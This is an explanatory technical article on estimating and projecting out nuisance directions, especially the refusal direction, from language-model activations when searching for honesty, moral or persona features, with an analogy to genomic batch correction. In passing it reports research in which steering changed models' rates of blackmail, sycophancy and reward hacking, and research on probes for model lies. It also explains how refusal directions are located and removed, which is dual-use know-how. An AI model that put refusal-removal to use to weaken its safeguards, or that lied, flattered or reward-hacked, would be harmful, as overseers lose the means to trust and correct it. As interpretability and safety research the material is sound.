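# Removing dominant nuisance directions before extracting value-relevant features from activations

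## Activations, directions and the parallel with genomic data

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers study to find out what a model represents as it produces an answer. The same list encodes many properties, such as the text's language, topic and tone, and whether the model is about to decline the request. A faint property, such as whether the model represents an act as wrong, may be obscured by a stronger one. One remedy is to estimate the strong signal, subtract it and search what remains. Geneticists have done this with their own data for about twenty years, and they have learned that the subtraction can also remove the wanted signal or create a false one.

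### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers, often several thousand of them, that the model computes at one layer for one token. The main pathway through the layers is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe it as a channel to which every component adds its output:

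h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector and h_ℓ is its activation at layer ℓ. Some components add information from other tokens, while others transform the token's own vector. Because h_ℓ is the sum of h_0 and these contributions, it is reasonable to try removing nuisance directions by subtraction.

A single coordinate of this sum rarely has a meaning of its own. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream favours one axis over another, so a property can lie along any direction. A direction is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) in activation space along which some property of the text or behaviour varies. The score of an activation h on a direction r is the dot product r·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them,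 which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that properties correspond to directions in a model's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The survey lists many cases that support the weak version, including honesty, sycophancy and refusal. Whether a search finds a direction can depend heavily on how the analyst frames the feature. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. A failed search for a value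 direction may therefore mean only that the analyst chose the wrong contrast.

### Three ways to find a direction, and one way to remove it

The simplest estimate of a direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation over one group of examples minus the average over another. Suppose activations had three coordinates and averaged (4, 5, 3) on requests a model refuses and (1, 1, 3) on requests it answers. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

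A linear probe is a classifier fitted to labelled activations, most often by logistic regression. It learns one weight per coordinate, and the weights together form a direction. Difference in means uses only the two groups' means, whereas a probe also depends on how the examples scatter around them, so the two methods can give different directions on the same data. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use that property, and the probe may have detected a correlated one instead.

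Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It centres the data and finds the direction along which they vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already found. These directions are the principal components. An analyst can also apply PCA to the differences between paired examples and take the first component as the concept's direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) discusses this variant alongside difference in means and notes reports that difference in means often recovers directions better. PCA ranks directions by variance rather than relevance, so it does worse when the target is faint. This also makes it useful for finding a strong nuisance, although the leading components will include anything else that varies strongly.

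Once the analyst has a nuisance direction r, projecting it out of an activation h means subtracting the component of h along r:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

For h = (2, 1, 3) and the r found above, r·h = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, so the component to subtract is (1.2, 1.6, 0), which leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The new vector's score on r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the target direction is (1, 0, 0), its score also falls, from 2 to 0.8, because its cosine with r is 0.6. The target's score is unaffected only if the target is at right angles to r. Models may also pack more features into their activations than there are dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so removing one direction should be expected to change the scores of some other features. More elaborate projections are designed to limit this effect. These calculations use stored copies of activations and don't change how the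 model runs.

### What researchers are looking for

"Value-relevant features" loosely refers to directions related to what a model treats as good, true or in character. Safety researchers want them because a model's answers can be misleading. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that a probe requires one dot product per response and might catch a lie that is undetectable from the transcript.

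A search for an honesty direction can also easily find the wrong feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only on contexts in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these contexts, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so the data cannot determine which of the two the probe has learned. *The Geometry of Lies* addresses a related problem. It studies models that deny knowing something they do know, and places the same denial after every question so that the wording of the reply cannot vary. The resulting direction separates lies from honest denials on two models, and narrowly on a third, but averaged over a wider benchmark it has no such advantage over a rival contrast.

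Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, contrasts activations on moral and neutral texts from three datasets and obtains a three-dimensional "moral subspace". *Value Entanglement* (2026) tests whether a morality direction is specific to morality or also affects a model's ratings of grammar and economic value. In some models, the different kinds of "good" overlap.

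Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree regardless of the facts, includes behaviors that have separate directions in a model's activations. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) estimates directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. The two agreement directions are hard to tell apart in early layers, but their cosine similarity falls to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stays nearly at right angles to both throughout the layers.

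Persona features describe the character a model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models act out 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and ran PCA on the average activation for each role. The first component ranged from fantastical characters to roles resembling the default assistant. The difference in mean activation between the default assistant and the other roles gave a similar direction (cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer). Movement along this direction predicted when models would slip into bizarre or harmful behaviour during long conversations.

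The best evidence that such directions affect behaviour comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotion words from stories written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shifting the model's activations along such vectors changed its stated preferences and its rates of blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The researchers take this as evidence about how emotion concepts function in the model and draw no conclusion about whether it has feelings.

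The nuisance in many of these searches is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues established this direction across 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They used harmful and harmless instructions to approximate the two groups, as many later studies have done.

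### The same problem in gene data

A gene-expression study measures the activity of thousands of genes in many samples of blood or tissue. The result is a matrix with a row for every sample and a column for every gene, and the usual aim is to find genes whose activity differs between patients and healthy people. Other variation makes those genes harder to find, including batch effects, which are differences caused by when, where or how a laboratory processed the samples. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* (Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual sources as reagents, experimenters, protocols and measuring platforms. *Revisiting batch effect correction* notes that even identical blood samples can give substantially different readings in separate batches.

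Leek (2014), in *svaseq*, writes the measured activity of gene i in sample j as a sum:

g_ij = b_i0 + b_i1·y_j + c_i·a_j + d_i·u_j + e_ij

The first term is the gene's baseline. The next three terms are the effects of y, the trait under study (say, disease); a, the known batch; and u, an artefact nobody recorded. The last term is measurement error. The coefficient d_i measures how strongly gene i responds to the unrecorded artefact. The coefficients for all genes form a vector that, ignoring its length, is the same kind of object as a refusal direction.

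Genotype data, which record the genetic variants each person carries, also contain a nuisance variable, ancestry. Variants differ in frequency between populations, and so do many diseases. If a disease is more common in one population, every variant that is more common there will correlate with it, including variants that do nothing. *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, a textbook chapter, calls this population stratification and describes the standard remedy, which is to compute principal components of the genotypes and include them in the statistical model as measures of ancestry. PCA works well for this because ancestry affects so many variants at once. *Tracing Sub-Structure in the European American Population with PCA-Informative Markers* simulated 1,000 people with 100,000 genetic markers each and found one significant component, which tracked ancestry. *Using ancestry-informative markers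 to identify fine structure across 15 populations* reports that in real data from Europe, the first two components line up closely with geography.

The terms translate as follows.

| Genomic study | Language-model study |
|---|---|
| Sample | Prompt |
| Gene or genetic marker | Coordinate of the activation |
| Batch or ancestry | Refusal |
| Disease status | Value label, such as "honest" or "morally wrong" |
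| How strongly each gene responds to the batch | How much each coordinate contributes to the refusal direction |

Both the terms and the warnings from genomics carry over to activations. In Leek's simulations, the batch estimate from plain principal components also contained part of the group difference, and correcting with it did worse than not correcting.

### Where the parallel is weak

Batch effects come from how samples are measured. The reagent lot has no part in the disease, and a laboratory can spread patients and healthy people evenly across batches, or run the same sample in two batches and compare the results. Refusal is a behaviour that developers train into a model, and the model computes it from the content of the request, for reasons that may include its values. An analyst also cannot easily assign refusals at random, because the requests that provoke them tend to have the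 most moral content. Ancestry is a closer match to refusal because it is a real property of the person. But ancestry comes before the disease and the disease cannot alter it, whereas refusal may be a product of the judgement the analyst hopes to find.

Genomic data and activations also differ in more technical ways. Leek's method relies on genes that the artefact affects and the disease does not. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect any coordinate to be free of the target, and researchers have to look for clean controls among prompts instead. A laboratory also usually knows which samples it ran on which day, whereas "refusal" covers a family of behaviours. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete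 requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

The first of these weaknesses is that refusal may itself be a product of values. This is a causal problem, and *Causal evidence in health decision making* defines three exact terms from epidemiology for it.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Suppose a refusal shifts the model's activations on the reply, and its apologetic wording leads human raters to label the reply "honest". Activations and labels will then correlate through refusal even if the model represents nothing about honesty, so removing refusal is appropriate in this case.

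A mediator is a step on the causal path between two variables. If a model represents a request as cruel, refuses for that reason, and therefore gives a curt reply, refusal mediates between the moral representation and the reply. Removing refusal cuts the path through which the value affects the reply. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) proposes a similar causal path from persona to refusal, as its title indicates.

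A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose that half of 100 requests are harmful, that half lack some necessary detail, and that these two properties are independent. A model that declines every request that is harmful or incomplete will decline 75 of them. Among those 75, every harmless request is incomplete, but only half of the harmful ones are. Harm and incompleteness are therefore negatively correlated among the refusals, though they are unrelated across all 100 requests. Adjusting for refusal can produce the same spurious correlation as selecting on it.

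The activations alone are not enough to tell which case applies. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* makes this point about observational data in general, where confounding, mediation and a collider can all produce the same regression coefficient. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model in which the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.3–0.5 with an axis that tracks which of two principles the model prioritizes. That overlap could arise because refusal carries some of the model's values or because both directions respond to harmful content. Removing the refusal direction left most of the axis's predictive power intact, which shows at least that the two directions are not the same.

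In an intervention on the open model OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped progressively larger parts of the moral subspace between matched pairs of requests and measured how much refusal and moral judgement shifted. Larger swaps shifted moral judgement more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what swapping a single harm direction could achieve. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace. This suggests that perceived harm in OLMo-3 is a common cause of refusal and moral judgement, and that refusal is probably not the main route by which the model's wider moral content acts. The test used 42 pairs and one model. A less thorough check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested instead that refusal depends on broad moral content there, so subtracting a refusal direction could be fairly harmless in OLMo-3 but damaging in Llama-3.1-8B.

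## When a strong signal hides a weak one, and whether refusal is such a signal

Subtracting a refusal direction can do damage, so an analyst should first check whether refusal is hiding a weaker signal. The usual reason to suspect this is a short algebraic argument showing how a strong signal can dominate the estimate of a weak one. The algebra is correct, but whether refusal is a strong signal has to be measured, and the answer depends on what it is compared with.

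### How a strong signal takes over an average

Suppose that an activation h is the sum of a refusal signal, a target signal and noise:

h = a·z·r + b·y·v + noise

Here z is 1 if the model refuses the request and 0 if it answers. The label y is 1 if the request has the property under study, such as describing something morally wrong, and 0 otherwise. The unit vectors r and v are the refusal and target directions, which are at right angles in this toy model. The sizes of the two signals are a and b. The noise averages to zero in every group.

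The analyst estimates v by the difference in means between the y = 1 group and the y = 0 group. The target term adds b·v to the first group's average and nothing to the second's. The refusal term adds a·r to each average in proportion to that group's refusal rate. If d is the refusal rate where y = 1 minus the rate where y = 0, then

difference in means = b·v + a·d·r

and the cosine between this estimate and the true target direction is b / √(b² + a²d²).

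If a = 10, b = 1 and d = 0.2, as when the model refuses 60% of the morally wrong requests and 40% of the others, the estimate is 2 units along r and 1 unit along v. Its cosine is about 0.45 with the target and 0.89 with refusal. A refusal moves an activation's score on the estimated direction by 10 × 0.89 = 8.9, twenty times as much as the target property does (1 × 0.45 = 0.45). If the two groups are equal in size and the noise is small, a cut-off halfway between their average scores separates refusals from answers and gets the moral label right only 60% of the time.

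Contamination depends on the product a·d, so if both groups have the same refusal rate, d is zero and the refusal term vanishes, however large a is. If the refusal signal is ten times as large as the target's, a gap of 0.1 in refusal rates makes the two parts of the estimate equal in size. A gap that size can arise by chance, since with 50 examples in each group and an overall refusal rate of one half, the standard deviation of d is 0.1 even if refusal and the target are unrelated. An analyst who wants a clean estimate therefore can't rely on random sampling and has to either match the refusal counts or project r out of the estimate. In this toy model, projection leaves exactly b·v, because r is known and at right angles to v.

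Some evaluations fix d at 1 by definition. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a method for finding the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) behind a model's social bias. The method counts a refusal as the fair response, and the heads it found had a causal effect on refusing but none on committing to an answer. In the toy model, d = 1 gives an estimate of (10, 1), whose cosine with the target is 0.10. The groups cannot be matched on refusal in this evaluation because every fair answer in the data is a refusal.

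The same thing happens in real activations with other nuisances. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built two training sets of equal size for each. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. The paper estimated each concept's direction from a shift in means. On the skewed data, the estimate had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction, which was found using topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. Subtraction therefore worked about as well as in the toy model, in a case where the nuisance had no special tie to the target.

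A nuisance can also enter through how an analyst sorts the examples. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When a model's failures fall mostly in one of those classes, contrasting successes with failures largely contrasts the two answer labels, so the resulting direction captures the model's preference for a label. Using the first principal component instead of the difference in means did not help, and steering with it reduced accuracy on the "follows" cases to 44.2%. An analyst who contrasts "ethical" with "unethical" replies, when most of the ethical ones are refusals, should likewise expect a direction that largely captures refusal.

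### Three meanings of "dominates"

The claim that refusal dominates a model's activations can refer to refusal's share of the variance across everything the model processes, its share of the variance within the analyst's chosen prompts, or its share of an estimated mean difference. These three shares can differ enormously for the same model and direction.

In the toy model, the variance along r is a²·p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of requests the model refuses. Suppose topic, language, style and everything else contribute 100 units of variance. In ordinary use, with 1 request in 100 refused, refusal adds 0.99 units, about 1% of the total. In a research dataset that is half harmful and half harmless requests, with every harmful one refused, it adds 25 units, or 20%, even though the refusal signal is equally strong and only the choice of prompts has changed. Refusal could account for nearly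 all of the mean difference between the harmful and harmless halves, because variation unrelated to the split averages out.

The usual harmful-versus-harmless contrast can show that refusal accounts for much of the variance, or much of the mean difference, in that dataset. It doesn't measure refusal's share of overall variance or show whether refusal contaminates a particular value direction. Contamination depends on how much refusal rates differ between the groups of data used to extract that direction.

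A fourth possible denominator is the change that training makes to a model. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests and fitted the linear map that best predicted its activations after training from those before. They then split the difference between this map and the identity map into orthogonal components, ordered by size. In later layers, the largest component predicted with high accuracy whether the model would refuse. Components taken directly from the trained model's activations failed to predict it. Refusal was therefore the main change from this training, but it did not stand out among the components of the model's activations.

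### How much of the variance is refusal

Reblitz-Richardson tests the premise most directly, using four open models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons at length before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson measures the refusal direction at the decision token, the last token the model reads before it starts its reply, and compares the variance along that direction with the variance along random directions.

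In OLMo-3, the refusal direction was at percentile 0.0 for variance. The positions that carry the refusal signal in GPT-OSS were also all in the lowest tenth. The three moral directions in OLMo-3, which come from the tokens of the request itself, were at percentiles 59, 36 and 16, and a persona direction was at 13. The same harmful-versus-harmless contrast in the OLMo-3 base model, before any training as an assistant, gave a direction at percentile 37. The contrast therefore doesn't necessarily produce a low-variance direction, and the low variance is a feature of the refusal mechanism that later training installed.

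This is good evidence against the idea that refusal is one of the main axes of variation, but "lowest tenth" sounds fainter than it is. The random directions are "covariance-matched", meaning that they favour the directions in which activations vary most. How much variance such a direction has depends on the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the data effectively occupy:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

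where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Ten equal components give a ratio of 10, and if one component holds nearly everything the ratio is close to 1. A covariance-matched random direction has on average about 1/PR of the total variance. At OLMo-3's decision token the ratio is 14.7, so if the comparison used activations from that token, a typical random direction carried about 7% of the variance. An average coordinate out of 4,096 carries 0.02%. Refusal could rank below nearly all the random directions and still have many times an average coordinate's share.

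Just before the reply, the activations of all four models occupy only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. At the decision token, this ratio is 14.7 for OLMo-3, 8.6 for Qwen, 10.2 for Llama and 12.8 for GPT-OSS (after rescaling each coordinate; 9.4 before). On the tokens of the request, it is above 40, 33 and 35 for the first three models. With so few dimensions at the decision token, even unrelated directions overlap by chance, and some standard tests for whether a direction lies inside a subspace stop working.

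In GPT-OSS, however, activations at the decision token vary most along the axis that separates refusing from complying. This is hard to reconcile with refusal ranking in the lowest tenth on the same model, unless the two measurements used different sets of prompts. A set with many refusals would spread the activations out along this axis, as in the toy calculation above.

In some of these models, a single outlier coordinate that is irrelevant to the study of values dominates the raw variance. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a companion paper on methods, Reblitz-Richardson reports that one coordinate holds 59% of the variance in Qwen and another holds 32% in Llama, against 1.4% for the largest in OLMo-3. Such outliers are known in some model families and are an exception to the rule that individual coordinates have no special significance.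 They reduce the participation ratio on the affected tokens to 1.0 in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation raises these ratios to 39 and 89. Before that correction, moral directions from different datasets in Qwen looked almost identical, with a cosine of 0.90, because they pointed largely along the outlier. Removing "the dominant direction" from raw Qwen activations would therefore remove this coordinate and leave refusal in place.

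Task and topic are also stronger candidates for a dominant signal than refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis, some with alarming but harmless content that the model wrongly refused. In the middle layers, activations grouped by task. The silhouette score measures how well clusters separate, on a scale from −1 to 1. It peaked at 0.45 for tasks and at 0.17 for wrongly refused versus answered requests within a task.

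Maskey and colleagues also ran PCA separately on each type of refusal. The first component explained more of the variance among correct refusals of harmful requests than among mistaken refusals, which needed substantially more components to reach 80%. Because each analysis included only refused prompts, these results don't show how much of the variance among all prompts is due to refusal. They do suggest that a single direction summarizes mistaken refusals less well, although some of the extra components probably reflect the variety of tasks those refusals came from.

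Persona appears to be a much larger signal than refusal. Lu and colleagues measured how much of the activation variance on 18,777 ordinary chat responses fell within the persona components from their role-playing experiment. The share was between 19.4% and 33.6% across their three models. Such figures for overall variance are rare in this literature, but these combine many components. Capturing 70% of the variation between roles took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The persona figures are also averaged over the tokens of the response, whereas the refusal measurements come from a single token before the response begins. These differences rule out an exact comparison, but the figures make it unlikely that refusal would hide character traits in ordinary chat data.

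Refusal can affect the behaviour under study without being the leading component. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether a model notices when researchers insert a concept into its activations. Refusal suppressed the model's reports of noticing, so the researchers checked whether the direction separating detected from undetected concepts was just the refusal direction. Across 500 concept vectors, the first principal component explained 18.4% of the variance and nearly coincided with the separating direction (cosine 0.97), but it was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09).

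Refusal's share of an estimated mean difference matters most to someone estimating a value direction from labelled examples. It is easy to check by squaring the cosine between the estimate and the refusal direction, which gives the share of the estimate's squared length that lies along refusal. In the toy example it is 80%. Reblitz-Richardson estimated a moral-judgement direction at the decision token by contrasting activations before approving and disapproving verdicts. Its cosine with refusal was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama, so the shares were 1%, 10% and under 1%. Random directions in a space this narrow can reach higher cosines than any of these. Contamination was probably small here because the models were answering in both conditions, which keeps the gap in refusal rates near zero. The priority axis in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, with cosines of 0.3–0.5, would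 have 9–25% of its squared length along refusal, though not all of that is necessarily contamination.

Refusal is thus a plausible dominant nuisance when the prompts provoke many refusals and the target label correlates with refusing. Most of the available evidence suggests that refusal does not dominate a chat model's activations in general.

### Variance is a poor guide to what a model uses

A low-variance signal can still be important, so an analyst cannot safely ignore it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, an easy one that is a simple sum of the inputs and a hard one that depends on them in a highly nonlinear way. The network learned both perfectly and read both out of its last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and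 the hard one for about 5%. The first several principal components separated the inputs by the easy property and showed almost nothing of the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the order of learning. Properties that a network learns first take up more of the variance, and the gap narrowed when they trained the hard property first. A network can also represent a nonlinear property in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the property's variance over more dimensions. They report similar biases in transformers, the architecture of language models. If moral judgement is a complicated function of a request and topic is a simple one, moral judgement would probably have little variance even if the model relies on it heavily.

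The converse also occurs. In the swapping experiment on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a full swap's effect each partial swap reproduced. The swaps used the directions along which paired moral and neutral texts differed most, starting with the highest-variance direction.

| Directions swapped | Share of the average moral–neutral difference they contain | Effect on refusal reproduced | Effect on moral judgement reproduced |
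|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The first direction, in the top row, had the highest variance and contained 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts. By the usual criteria it would be an excellent "moral direction", but swapping it alone barely changed either outcome. The directions that changed the model's judgements were among the lower-ranked PCA directions, and they accounted for barely two more percentage points of the average difference.

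In the lower rows, refusal levels off near 0.24 while moral judgement climbs to 0.66. Swapping one harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. The levelling-off is better supported than the gap between refusal and judgement. At 16 directions, the 95% interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes 0.66, but the 0.66 is also an uncertain estimate. Reblitz-Richardson reports one version of the difference between the two effects as 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Because this interval includes zero, the experiment does not rule out that refusal and judgement draw equally on moral content. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that about 140 pairs would be enough to tell whether they do, compared with the 42 in the experiment.

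Even if refusal accounts for little of the variance, removing it may not be safe. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction also made the model worse at moral judgement.

### Why searches without labels are most exposed

Labels offer some protection against a strong nuisance. In the toy model, a difference in means picks up refusal in proportion to a·d, so balancing the refusal rates eliminates the problem. Balancing doesn't fix PCA, because PCA doesn't use labels. If half of all requests are refused and half have the target property, the variance is a²/4 = 25 along refusal and b²/4 = 0.25 along the target. This ratio of 100 to 1 stays the same when refusal and the target are unrelated and d is zero. The first component will be refusal for any choice of examples in which half the requests are refused.

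Researchers nevertheless want methods that need no labels, because they hope to learn what a model knows in cases where people don't know the answer or would label it wrongly. The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It takes a question and completes it once with "yes" and once with "no", then records the activations for both. Next it subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from each of them, and likewise for "no", so that the choice of word is no longer the most obvious difference. Finally, it fits a probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version, by minimising

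[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that gives both a probability of one half. The hope was that few things in a model other than its knowledge would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy these conditions, even one as arbitrary as whether the question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms are zero. The proof shows only that such a probe would be optimal. Whether a linear probe can express the property, and whether training will find that probe, depends on the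 activations.

Their experiments showed that training often does find it. They asked the language model Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding the word "banana" to a random half of the prompts and "shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews, which had been high, dropped to 50%, or chance. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, now separated the prompts by the added word, and many runs of contrast-consistent search did so with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and all the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The first three principal components still showed a grouping by sentiment within the more prominent grouping by Alice's opinion, so the sentiment information was still present, but the methods had picked the larger signal.

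It is not obvious why the added word should matter, since it appears in both members of a pair and ought to cancel when they are compared. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations, such as "positive" together with "banana", and these don't cancel. They also show why the larger signal wins. Let X and Y be the scores of the two members of a pair along some direction, each with mean zero after the subtraction. The variance of their difference is

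Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E denotes an average over all pairs. It is large if the scores are far from zero and opposite in sign, which is also what makes a probe confident and consistent. A search for consistency is therefore close to a search for variance, and Farquhar and colleagues did find that contrast-consistent search and PCA made similar predictions.

Some of these results have held up less well than others. In one experiment, the prompt described Alice's attitude to companies without stating her opinion of each example, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models. In a version of the model T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues got a clear effect only when Alice repeated her view several times.

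Later work has confirmed that newer methods have the same general problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces an algorithm that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. To show its limits, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and had the algorithm label which poem in each pair was better. It did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

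In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with distractors closer to those that worry safety researchers. The task was to tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost under 5 points with extra punctuation and under 2 with a change of tense, so the loss seemed to grow with how salient the distractor was to the model. On a set of political statements, nearly every method sorted by political leaning even when prompted for factual correctness, except for a set of methods that pooled many principal components. Normalising clusters of activations separately, the remedy Laurito and colleagues had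 proposed, did not change Canavan and colleagues' conclusions.

None of these experiments included refusal among the distractors, and Canavan and colleagues used a model without the later training that teaches models to refuse. Unsupervised searches in a chat model would probably find refusal if many of the prompts provoked it, as the toy model predicts. The variance measurements suggest that, with ordinary prompts, the searches would find an outlier coordinate, the task or the persona before refusal.

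## Estimating the nuisance: contrasts, neutral text and the number of dimensions

Before subtracting refusal, an analyst has to estimate which directions in the activations carry it. The estimate comes from a chosen set of texts and also picks up whatever else varied in them, so the subtraction removes that too. Researchers mostly use either a contrast between labelled groups of prompts or the natural variation in text that lacks the target. In both cases, they also have to choose how many dimensions to remove.

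### What the usual contrast contains

Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts is still standard. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, for example, uses 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca.

These groups differ in how often a chat model refuses them, but also in harmfulness, subject matter and the phrasing habits of whoever compiled each dataset. Maskey and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained probes to tell correct refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The probes were highly accurate from the first layer, where a model has done very little processing. Maskey and colleagues suspect the probes had picked up vocabulary and dataset differences.

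Filtering the prompts doesn't solve this. Arditi and colleagues scored each prompt by log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the total probability the model gives to the usual opening words of a refusal. They dropped harmful prompts with negative scores and harmless prompts with positive scores from their validation and test data. Filtering the estimation data in the same way gives purer groups, but it leaves only harmful prompts that the model would probably refuse and harmless prompts that it would probably answer, so no calculation on those prompts can separate harm from refusal.

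Suppose harmfulness adds 4 units to the activations along one direction and refusal adds 3 units along another at right angles to it. The contrast gives (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to unit length. Projecting out the contrast direction removes most of the harm signal (0.8² = 64% of the harm direction's squared length) but only 0.6² = 36% of the squared length of the refusal direction.

A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of harm and refusal. Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split a set of 400 prompts per group into random halves and estimated OLMo-3's refusal direction from each half. The estimates agreed with a reliability of 0.99. This rules out sampling noise as a serious problem, but a direction that mixes harm and refusal would be just as reproducible.

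### Evidence that harm and refusal are separate

The example assumes that models represent harm and refusal along different directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give good evidence for this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They looked at the last token of the user's request and at the decision token, which comes after the formatting markers that a chat template adds.

At each position, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered, then checked where the exceptions fell. At the decision token, the exceptions clustered by the model's behaviour, so harmful requests that the model answered sat among the harmless ones. At the end of the request, the exceptions clustered by harmfulness.

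Token position is therefore part of the design of a contrast. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, uses only the tokens after the request, partly to limit how much of the prompt's content enters the estimate. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on GPT-OSS, a harm direction from the end of the request had a cosine of only 0.16 with a refusal direction from further downstream. When both directions came from the end of the request and from overlapping sets of prompts, the cosine was 0.977, which Reblitz-Richardson calls close to tautological. Inside the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49.

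Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations of harmless requests along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. The researchers concluded that the push along the refusal direction had not changed the model's judgement of harm.

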